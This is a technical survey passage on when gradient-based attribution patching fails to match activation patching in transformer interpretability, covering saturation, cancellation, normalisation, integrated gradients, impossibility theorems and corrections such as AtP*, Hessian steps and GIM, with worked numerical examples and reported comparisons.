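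Taking the gradient at the other end doesn't always fix the problem. A gradient from the clean prompt, as in noising, misses a key that a head attends to firmly on that prompt. A gradient from the corrupted prompt would catch that key but miss one that the head attends to firmly only on the corrupted prompt. If a patch moves $z$ from 6 to −6, the softmax is nearly flat at both ends, so the gradient at either end predicts a change in attention weight of about 0.030, when the actual change is 0.995. Changing ends also changes the experiment from noising to denoising, and when other activations differ between the prompts, the true effects of the two experiments can differ. The correction in Kramár and colleagues' AtP\* avoids the choice by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it.

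Saturation can also produce false positives. The sigmoid is steepest at $z = 0$, where its slope is 0.25, so the predicted effect of patching $z$ from 0 to 8 is 2.0, while the true effect is 0.50.

### Cancellation

A component can also score near zero when every slope along its paths is large. Suppose it raises the metric by 1.00 directly, and a later layer responds by lowering the metric by 0.95, so the total effect is 0.05. With a logit difference as the metric and the last normalisation held fixed, the direct effect is linear, so the gradient gives it exactly. The indirect effect passes through further non-linear functions. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the indirect estimate is −0.9975 and the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. If the gradient understates it by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0975, nearly double the true value.

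The relative error of the total equals the relative error of the indirect effect multiplied by the ratio of the indirect effect to the total. That ratio is 19 here, so an approximation accurate to within 5% on each path can be off by 95% on the total.

Such an error matters when 0.05 is a large effect for the network, in which most nodes have almost none. But if a researcher wants to detect the component's two large, opposing effects, a more accurate derivative would not help, because activation patching would also give 0.05. Detecting them requires testing the paths separately or removing one of the later layers from the gradient calculation.

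Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of cancellation depends heavily on the pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs makes it less harmful. But positive and negative effects can also cancel in the average. A node that raises the metric by 2 on one pair and lowers it by 2 on another has a mean effect of zero. The researchers therefore take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging.

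### Normalisation and products

Normalisation creates a zero that doesn't depend on the size of the patch. Take the simplest version, $f(x) = x/\lVert x\rVert$, at the point $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. The output is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the Jacobian is

$$J = \frac{1}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.128 & -0.096 \\ -0.096 & 0.072\end{pmatrix}$$

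Multiplying $J$ by $(3,4)$ gives $(0, 0)$ because lengthening or shortening $x$ leaves $x/\lVert x\rVert$ unchanged, so the derivative along $x$ is zero. *Transforming Rank* (2026) similarly describes the Jacobian of RMSNorm as a rescaling combined with a projection that removes the component along $x$.

For any metric with gradient $g$ at the output, the gradient-times-activation scores at the input sum to $g^\top J x = 0$, even though $x$ completely determines the output. For LayerNorm, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculated in *XAI for Transformers* that the fraction of the total score that remains after the step back through the layer is $1 - \mathrm{Var}/(\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var})$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the input and $\varepsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000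 remains.

The scores of the separate parts don't all vanish. Suppose one component writes $(3, 0)$, another writes $(0, 4)$, and the metric is the first output. Their scores are 0.384 and −0.384. Removing the first component would lower the metric by 0.6, and removing the second would raise it by 0.4, so both signs are right and the second estimate is quite accurate. But the scores can't be read as shares of a total, because they sum to zero.

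The same projection affects scores based on differences. If a patch replaces $(3,4)$ with $(-3,-4)$, the output changes sign, but the change in the input lies along $x$, so the predicted change in the output is zero. Patches to single neurons rarely come near this case, but patches to a whole residual stream can come closer, because two prompts often produce vectors of similar length that point in different directions. Kramár and colleagues calculate that treating the length as a constant in the backward pass removes the error when the two lengths are equal, but mostly makes the estimate worse when the patched vector is close to the original.

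Products cause the opposite error. In $m = 2a + ab$ with $(a,b) = (1,3)$, gradient times activation gave scores of 5 and 3, which add up to 8, although the metric is only 5. The total is 3 too high because each factor received full credit for the product $ab$. More generally, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove in *LibraGrad* that if the scores for each of two functions, including the scores of bias terms, add up to that function's value, then the scores for their product add up to twice its value, and those for their quotient add up to zero. In transformers, attention multiplies weights by values, and many recent models also have MLPs that multiply two branches together. Both factors in an attention head depend on the same token vectors. Ali and colleagues find that the total then changes by a term that depends on the covariance between the attention scores and those vectors,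 so gradient times activation can give a head too much or too little credit.

### Metrics with no slope at the starting point

Some metrics make every score zero, whatever the network computes. The main example is the KL divergence from the unpatched output, which is at its minimum before the patch, so its gradient there is zero.

Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a patch makes them equal. The KL divergence between the original and patched distributions rises from 0 to 0.368. Its derivative with respect to each logit is the new probability minus the old one, which is zero before the patch, so attribution patching predicts no change. The quadratic term gives 0.217, more than half of the true value.

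The difficulty disappears if we take the gradient anywhere else. In denoising, the gradient comes from the corrupted run, where the divergence from the clean output is normally above zero and has a nonzero gradient. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) proposed edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which uses gradients at blends of the two prompts and so also works with KL divergence. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that using EAP-IG with KL divergence has an advantage, since researchers often judge the finished circuit by its KL divergence from the full model.

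A milder form of the problem affects log-probabilities. The slope of the correct token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If $p$ is 0.999 and a patch lowers that logit by 10, the slope predicts a fall of 0.01, but the true fall is about 3.14. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses this metric, warns that first-order scores are unreliable wherever the gradient on the clean prompt is close to zero. A logit difference avoids this error because it is linear in the logits. However, Kramár and colleagues caution that it depends on the choice of the second token, and a prompt with several plausible continuations may not have an obvious one.

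### Integrated gradients

If the slope at one point is unrepresentative, an obvious remedy is to average the slopes along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this method integrated gradients. For an input $x$ and a reference input $x'$, the baseline, the score of coordinate $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

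"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" motivates integrated gradients with the function $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at the input is zero. Along the path from the baseline to the input, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output.

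This agreement is an instance of completeness, the axiom that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the slope of $F$ along a path gives the change in $F$ between the endpoints. In the sigmoid example, the exact integral is 0.878 in either direction.

Completeness fixes the sum and leaves open how to divide it among the inputs. In $m = 2a + ab$, the metric rises by 4.1 from the corrupted values $(0.9, -1)$ to the clean values $(1, 3)$. The division depends on the route:

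| Baseline and path | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt, $a$ moves first | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Corrupted prompt, $b$ moves first | 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Corrupted prompt, straight line | 0.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Zero, straight line | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

The first two paths each assign the whole interaction of 0.4 to one activation or the other, and the straight line splits it equally between them. Changing the baseline has a larger effect, because $a$ ranks first when the baseline is zero.

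Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry. They argue that, among methods that use a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles and have identical values. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths satisfy all the remaining axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under other sets of axioms. One set combines completeness and linearity with a zero score for irrelevant inputs and a stronger symmetry condition. These proofs don't establish whether the axioms suit a given question. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, integrated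 gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, while a method that averages over the orders in which the inputs can change assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline in which every embedding is zero, while acknowledging that it isn't a valid input. Its text models were a convolutional classifier and an older recurrent translation system. In a transformer, normalisation can make this baseline a bad choice. Every point on the line from 0 to $x$ is a multiple of $x$, so $x/\lVert x\rVert$ is constant along the line and its derivative there is zero, except at 0, where the function is undefined. Averaging the derivative over any fixed number of steps therefore gives zero too. With a small $\varepsilon$ in the denominator, the exact integral is complete again,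 but nearly all of it comes from a short interval next to zero that the steps can miss. A corrupted prompt is a safer baseline because the model actually produces its activations.

Software approximates the integral with a sum, and each step needs its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5% of the integral, and used 100 to 1,000 for the translation system. They advise checking the sum of the scores against $F(x) - F(x')$ and adding steps if they differ. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the gradient at the middle of each interval, so the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. Taking it at one end of each interval makes the error shrink only in proportion to the number of steps. For the sigmoid between −2 and 6, where the true value is 0.878, four midpoints give 0.890 and four right-hand endpoints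 give 0.750.

Integrated gradients is unnecessary for measuring the total effect of one component, because the exact integral over that component's activation equals the result of activation patching, which takes a single forward pass. It saves time only when one set of steps serves many components. EAP-IG does this by interpolating the input embeddings and computing gradients at every component. But all the activations then change at once, and those inside the network don't follow straight lines, so the scores no longer match the effects of separate patches and need not add up exactly.

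### What a complete score cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines what a person can infer from complete scores. Its theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorems therefore apply to integrated gradients and to SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

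The user in their setting sees the score of one feature and must decide between two hypotheses about how the output changes when that feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. "The output increases" and "the output decreases" would be such a pair. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both for the least favourable model. The main theorem states that

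$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the score can guarantee more than guessing.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values outside the neighbourhood, and the baseline must put some weight on values there. For integrated gradients, this means the baseline is not right next to the input. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood with two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this for any piecewise linear behaviour. Linear models can't, and the common methods all give correct answers for them.

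Three functions of one variable show how the proof works. Let the input be 1 and the baseline be 0, and let the neighbourhood be all points within 0.2 of the input.

- Function A is $f(x) = x$.
- Function B rises from 0 to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$ and then falls with a slope of −1.
- Function C falls from 1 to 0.8 at $x = 0.8$ and then coincides with A.

Completeness requires the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, which is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A and B have the same score although one increases at the input and the other decreases. A and C behave identically near the input but have different scores. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any score, the class contains a model with both.

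The theorem shows that a common inference in interpretability is invalid. A neuron can have an integrated-gradients score of +1 relative to a corrupted prompt even if raising its activation slightly would not raise the metric, and it can have a score of zero even if the metric is sensitive to it. The theorem doesn't change what the score itself means. For A and B, the metric is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline.

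Attribution patching's scores aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In the example with $a$ and $b$, they summed to −4.5, but the metric changed by −4.1. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient either, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly separates sensitive from insensitive features when the changes are small enough. But it can fail for larger changes, as the same three functions show. A and C both have a slope of 1 at the input, so if a patch sets $x$ to 0, attribution patching predicts a change of −1 for both. The true change is −1 for A and 0 for C.

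Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the problem isn't limited to the worst-case models the theorem considers, which training may never produce. First, for the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25 to 50% of cases. Second, they trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets and used the scores to predict the effect of local changes. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks but no better on images. These results show that ordinary training doesn't remove the problem, but they don't show how often it occurs in language models, because none of the networks was a transformer.

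*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The result concerns cases where several equally good models rely on different features, so it bears on claims about which features are important in a dataset. A researcher studying the components of one fixed network doesn't face that ambiguity.

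Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and evaluating the model at the points that would answer it. For a model whose output changes no faster than its input, they estimate that it would take about 20,000 evaluations to detect whether any of ten features affects the output within a small neighbourhood, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Activation patching needs only one evaluation per component because it measures the effect of one specified replacement.

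## Measured agreement with activation patching, component by component

To measure how often gradient estimates fail in trained networks, researchers compute the estimate for a component, run activation patching on the same component, and compare the results. They have tested attention heads, neurons and whole layers, in language models with up to 32 billion parameters and in models that control robots. In most of the language models, attribution patching ranks components well enough to guide a search. But its estimates of individual effects can be far off, sometimes for the components that matter most.

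### How many patches it takes to find the largest effects

Kramár and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison, on four models from the open Pythia family with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One set of nodes contained every MLP neuron, and another contained each attention head's query, key, value and output vectors, with a separate node for each token position. The metric was the negative log-probability of the correct next token. Some prompt pairs had a clear structure, such as "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" and "City: Beijing, Country: China". One pair was two unrelated passages of ordinary text. They also averaged effects over 120 pairs of name sentences and 100 pairs that call for "a" or "an".

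They measure how many forward passes it takes to find the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects, including the passes needed to compute the scores. A researcher sorts the nodes by the absolute value of their scores and patches them one at a time from the top until all $K$ have been covered. A perfect ranking would need only $K$ patches. A false positive therefore adds one patch, while an important node at estimated rank 50,000 means the search takes about 50,000.

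Attribution patching beat every alternative tested. One patched nodes in random order, and others patched groups of nodes together and then searched inside the groups with large effects. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the two unrelated passages, so its success doesn't depend on a carefully matched pair. The search also took much less compute when the goal was to find 90% of the top nodes instead of all of them, so a small minority of badly ranked nodes accounted for much of the compute.

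### Recomputing the softmax

In Pythia 12B, many of the badly ranked nodes on the Barcelona pair were queries and keys whose patches substantially changed an attention weight. Saturation would produce this pattern, which is why Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax in AtP\*.

To score a query, the researcher saves the queries from the corrupted run and the keys from the clean run. Combining the corrupted query with the clean keys and applying the softmax gives the attention weights that the head would have after the patch. The score is the change in each weight multiplied by the metric's gradient with respect to that weight, summed over all positions.

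Keys take more computation to correct because every later position can attend to them. Patching one key changes only one attention score per query, so the new weight on that key can be computed with a sigmoid, and all the other weights of that query change by a common factor. If the weight on the patched key goes from $w$ to $w'$, the factor is $(1-w')/(1-w)$. In the earlier example, the weight fell from 0.998 to 0.119, so each of the other weights grows about 356-fold. The corrected estimate uses the true change of −0.878 instead of the −0.020 predicted from the slope. Because of the common factor, the computation grows with the square of the prompt length instead of the cube. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

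### Dropping one layer's gradient at a time

GradDrop, the second part of AtP\*, deals with cancellation. For each layer in turn, it sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero and recomputes every node's score. A node's final score is the sum of the absolute values of its recomputed scores, divided by $L-1$, where $L$ is the number of layers. The divisor is $L-1$ rather than $L$ because dropping the node's own layer always gives a score of zero.

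Take the earlier node with a direct effect of 1.00, an indirect effect of −0.95 through one later layer, and an estimated total of 0.0025 where the truth was 0.05. In a model with 32 layers, dropping the cancelling layer leaves 1.00, dropping the node's own layer leaves 0, and dropping any of the other 30 leaves 0.0025. The final score is

$$\frac{1.00 + 30 \times 0.0025}{31} \approx 0.035,$$

which is 14 times the original estimate and high enough to move the node far up the ranking. With 12 layers, the same calculation would give 0.093. The result is useful for ranking, but it no longer estimates the size of the effect.

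To check whether cancellation explained why some neurons needed GradDrop, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The three worst cases had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect. The two high ratios fit this explanation. The third neuron has no direct effect to cancel, so any cancellation must occur between its indirect paths.

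GradDrop needs about one backward pass per layer, and it helps less when a researcher averages over many prompt pairs, because cancellation varies widely between pairs. The paper recommends all of AtP\* for a single pair. For many pairs, it recommends only the softmax correction for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### A bound on the nodes that the search missed

A ranking doesn't guarantee that the remaining nodes are unimportant. To put an upper limit on the effects a ranking might miss, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of nodes, including each node with a probability of 1 or 3%, and record how much each subset changes the metric. They estimate a node's own effect by taking the average effect of the subsets that contain it and subtracting the average effect of those that don't. They then use a t-test to check whether the data are compatible with an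 effect of at least $\theta$. The smallest $\theta$ that the test can reject for every node outside the top 1,024 is an upper limit on the largest effect the search missed. They compute this limit at confidence levels of 90, 99 and 99.9%, and it tightens as the number of subsets grows.

The bound depends on the assumption that the nodes' effects roughly add up. If the effects interact in pairs, the estimate for a node has an error equal to the inclusion probability times the sum of that node's interactions with all other nodes, so small subsets work better. The test can take many samples for a single pair of prompts, but it takes relatively little compute over a set of prompts because each sample can use a different pair.

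This study measured only how well the scores rank the nodes. It doesn't report how close the estimated effects are to the true ones, or how many high scores are false positives.

### Estimating the error before patching

Zhang and Wang measured effect sizes. They also wanted to predict which estimates to distrust, so they compare the first term that attribution patching drops with the estimate itself. If $\hat\Delta = g\cdot\delta$ is the estimate, their reliability score is

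$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A score near zero means curvature barely alters the estimate, while a score near 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. In the saturated example, the score is about 4. The quadratic term can therefore reveal a bad estimate even when adding the term doesn't fix it.

The one-step correction adds $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ to the estimate. The Hessian $H$ with respect to a large activation has far too many entries to compute, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$. Software first computes the gradient $g$ and keeps the computation graph. It then differentiates the scalar $g\cdot\delta$ with respect to the activation to get $H\delta$, and takes the dot product with $\delta$. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

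For long patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path from $h$ to $h+\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and recompute the gradient and the quadratic term at the start of each. Under their smoothness assumption, the bound on the remaining error shrinks as $1/K^2$. In the saturated example, the predicted change with five steps is −0.920, close to the true −0.878.

On Pythia-410M, they tested how well the reliability score detected estimates that were wrong by more than half. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of components. Of the flagged components, 36% had such errors, and the score caught 89% of all such errors. Out of 1,000 components, a researcher would recheck 400, find 144 bad estimates and miss about 18. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, correcting only the components with a score above 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation.

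### The size of the errors

Zhang and Wang's main results cover the five components with the largest true effects. They average the absolute errors of these five estimates and divide by the range of the true effects. The tests included the name task, factual prompts, and a task in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In this comparison, integrated gradients moves one head at a time in ten steps.

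| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
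| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |

In Pythia-410M, correcting with a single step more than doubles the error on the name task, because the patches are so long that the quadratic term overshoots. Using five steps fixes this, but the error is then only about four percentage points lower than with plain attribution patching. The correction works very well for names in GPT-2 and Llama, but hardly at all for facts in Llama.

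The paper's text reports that one step reduces the top-five error of attention heads by 72 to 90%, which doesn't match these figures. The reduction is 34% for names in GPT-2 (from 18.07 to 12.00%) and only 4% for facts in Pythia-410M. The detailed results show that the larger numbers are medians over prompts of the percentage fall in relative error, and that they cover all the heads tested, not just the top five. The median error of a head was only 4.1 to 7.4% before the correction, so the correction helps typical heads most, though their estimates were already good, and helps less with the few heads a researcher most wants to measure. A separate figure of 82%, for names in Llama, does use the top-five error, but with five steps.

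The errors that remain after several steps are hard to explain as a failure of the approximation. With enough steps, the Hessian correction and integrated gradients should both converge on the exact effect of a single patch. They come close for names in GPT-2, but for facts, both still have errors near 41% in Gemma-2-2B and 64% in Pythia-410M. Extra steps don't eliminate the error. For names in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients has an error of 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. Since the two methods agree with each other but not with the measured effect, they are probably integrating something slightly different from it.

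Zhang and Wang don't explain the gap, but a possible cause for the Hessian correction is a calculation in their appendix that moves all components at once and reads off each one's part of $H\delta$. That part includes interactions with every other component, which a single patch doesn't trigger. In the earlier example $m = 2a + ab$, this shared calculation would add an error of 0.2 to each of the exact estimates, −0.5 for $a$ and −4 for $b$. Zhang and Wang count the compute separately for each head in their main results, so it isn't clear that they used the shared calculation there. It also wouldn't explain why integrated gradients, which moves one head at a time, has the same problem.

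### A head that attribution patching nearly missed

Attribution patching can underestimate a head's effect so much that a search relying on its rankings misses the head. On 50 name prompts in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found that L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest among 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 heads in that ranking would have missed it.

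The quadratic term for this head was 0.230, larger than the estimate, so its reliability score of 1.32 was far above the threshold. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head up to 12th place. With the correction, the ten highest estimates included nine of the true top ten heads instead of eight.

The correction hardly changed the order of the full list of heads. Kendall's rank correlation with the true order, which is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after. On this task, a better estimate of effect size mattered mainly for a few heads near the cut-off.

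### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that the dominant error comes from the rest of the network rather than the patched component. They found that the curvature of the metric was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and that the correlation between the two was 0.04. A correction that used only the activation function's curvature had an error of more than 750%.

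This comparison doesn't settle the matter. If a neuron turns its input $z$ into $y = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2m}{dz^2} = \frac{dm}{dy}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2m}{dy^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

The first term on the right is the neuron's own curvature, scaled by how strongly the metric depends on the neuron. The second comes from the layers after it. Zhang and Wang compared the left-hand side with $f''(z)$ alone, without the factor $dm/dy$, so the two could fail to match even if the neuron's own curvature accounted for the whole error.

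Other results in the same paper suggest that the activation function accounts for most of the error for neurons. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function is the same experiment, because later layers receive only the function's output, $y$. But in Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% with the gradient taken before the function and 4.3% with the gradient taken after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35.4% and 6.2%. The estimate taken after the function contains only the error from later layers, so researchers can avoid the rest, with no downside, by taking the gradient there. Kramár and colleagues did so for this reason.

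For attention heads, Zhang and Wang patched the head's output, which comes after the softmax, so all of the error must come from later layers. A correction for the whole network is most useful in this case.

### Learning the error from a few real patches

Actually patching some components can also show how wrong the estimates are for the rest. In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang proposed Guided-AP, a method based on this idea, in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. It relies on two regularities. Many components' errors tend to have the same sign on a single prompt, and each component's estimate tends to be wrong in the same way across many prompts for one task.

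On a single prompt, the method uses part of a fixed budget to patch a sample of components with high, middle and low estimates. It adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate, then uses the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. Suppose five sampled components have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50. The median is 0.03, but the extreme component raises the mean to 0.124, which would be too large a correction for the other four. With 256 patches per layer on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, the method reduced the average error by 17 to 26% on three tasks, compared with patching only the neurons with the largest estimates for the same amount of time. The order of the unchecked neurons' signed estimates doesn't change, because they all shift by the same amount.

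The gains are larger for a component's average effect over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues patched attention heads on a few calibration prompts, calculated the mean error of each head's estimate, and added it to that head's average estimate on new prompts. For factual completion, this cut the error by 75 to 79% without patching the new prompts. Using the average patched effect from the calibration prompts instead gave 6 to 15 times as much error, presumably because a head's effect varies more between prompts than the error of its estimate does. They project that the method will save more computation than the calibration uses within a few thousand prompts.

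Their analysis also distinguishes correcting an estimate, which requires the sign of past errors, from choosing what to patch, which requires their size. If a head's estimate is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest, its mean error is zero and no fixed correction helps, but the head is a good candidate for actual patching.

### Two robot models, two different answers

Good agreement in one network doesn't carry over to another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the two methods in models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They corrupted only the instruction, for instance by swapping "left" for "right", replacing a noun with the name of an absent object, or deleting the text. They patched the attention output of whole layers in the part of each model that generates actions,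 and measured the error of the predicted movement relative to a recorded demonstration.

The estimates and the true effects had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The worst disagreements in π0.5 came from changes of direction. In four layers, attribution patching predicted tiny positive effects, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the real patches gave much larger negative effects, roughly −0.05 to −0.35. Leaving out the direction changes raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't account for the whole failure.

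Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that non-linear effects accumulate over the layers that follow a patch, and that changes of direction may push some layers into saturation. Patches to whole layers are also large, and Kramár and colleagues had advised using real patches for them. But the estimates worked in GR00T, which received the same kind of patches. The two models differ in how instructions reach the action module, among other things, so the study cannot isolate the cause. A few real patches at the start would have exposed the problem in π0.5. GR00T would need them too, because a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size. The correlation would be exactly 1 even if every estimate were a tenth of the true effect.

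### When several attention scores change together

The comparisons so far use the effect of patching one component as the target. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this target understates importance when a head attends to several positions that hold the same information. If the score of one position falls, the softmax moves attention weight to the others, and the head's output barely changes.

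Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on position $j$, $a_j$ the score before the softmax, and $g_j$ the slope of the metric with respect to the weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Each term compares position $j$ with a position that would gain or lose weight in exchange. If all positions with substantial weight have the same $g$, the differences between them are zero. Only positions with tiny weights then contribute to the gradient, so it is close to zero even when every $g_j$ is large.

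Suppose an attention head has scores of 5, 5 and 0 for three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, and the metric is its output, 0.997. Lowering one of the high scores to 0 reduces the output by only 0.003, but lowering both reduces it by 0.330. Attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.008 for either score alone and 0.017 for both. The prediction is off by only about 0.005 for a single change, but is about 20 times too small for the joint one.

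Edin and colleagues' remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three places. At each softmax, it recomputes the weights at a higher temperature (2 in their experiments), which makes them more equal. In the example, the product of weights that determines the slope rises from 0.0017 to 0.019 because the third position now has more weight. GIM also treats the scale factor in each normalisation as a constant. Where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied, it halves the gradient so that neither factor receives full credit for the product.

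Every input to the tested models contained groups of positions with nearly equal slopes, with an average of 65 to 1,200 such groups per input. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The modified gradient also matched the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did.

GIM agrees poorly with patches of single heads. Zhang and Wang found that its top-five error was higher than that of plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. For names in GPT-2, GIM's error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. The one exception was the year task in GPT-2, where GIM reduced the error from 44.06% to 41.35%.

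The difference in targets explains much of this. In the three-position example, a larger slope brings the estimate closer to the joint effect and further from the effect of a single change. Patching an early head sometimes shifts many scores in later layers together, but GIM assumes that they always shift together. Halving the gradient has a similar weakness, because it introduces an error when a patch changes only one factor of a product and the ordinary gradient is already correct. Edin and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications.

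GIM improved single-head accuracy in another comparison by Zhang and Wang, which covered heads throughout Pythia-410M and not just the top five. It lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, and their own version of AtP\* lowered it to 2.9%. The AtP\* result is weak evidence about the original method, because Zhang and Wang describe GradDrop as acting on components whose activation changes region, whereas Kramár and colleagues drop whole layers one at a time.

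### Agreement with patching is not agreement with the mechanism

In the three-position example, a researcher who patched each score separately would find almost no effect, and attribution patching would give the same result. Both methods would miss two scores that the output depends on. Their agreement would still count as a success in a comparison between them, because the comparison tests only whether attribution patching can replace the slower method. Zhang and colleagues also caution that accurate effects for single components don't imply that a circuit built from those components will reproduce the model's behaviour.

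Measured agreement also depends on which patching experiment serves as the reference. On the same name task in Pythia 12B, Kramár and colleagues found that AtP\* agreed notably less well with denoising than with noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

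## Control experiments on gradients and on activation patching

Two methods can agree because they share an error, so researchers have also tested gradients and activation patching separately, in cases where they already know something about the right answer. For example, a score that describes what a network has learned should change when researchers erase that learning, and a model's circuit for a task shouldn't depend much on which typical prompts they used.

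### Networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some saliency maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained network. They proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map hardly changes in these tests, it can't explain what the network learned.

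Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, gave almost the same maps whatever the weights were. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In an image of a bird, the outline stayed visible even after several blocks of the network had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed close to the original. When pixels were ranked by signed score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights. The outline stays visible because these methods multiply by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero for any weights.

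Attribution patching has the same property, because it multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations. The two prompts produce identical activations at every position before the first changed token, so the scores there are zero in both trained and random networks. A heat map that is blank up to the changed word and bright afterwards is therefore not evidence of training, and only the pattern of scores among the remaining nodes can show an effect of training.

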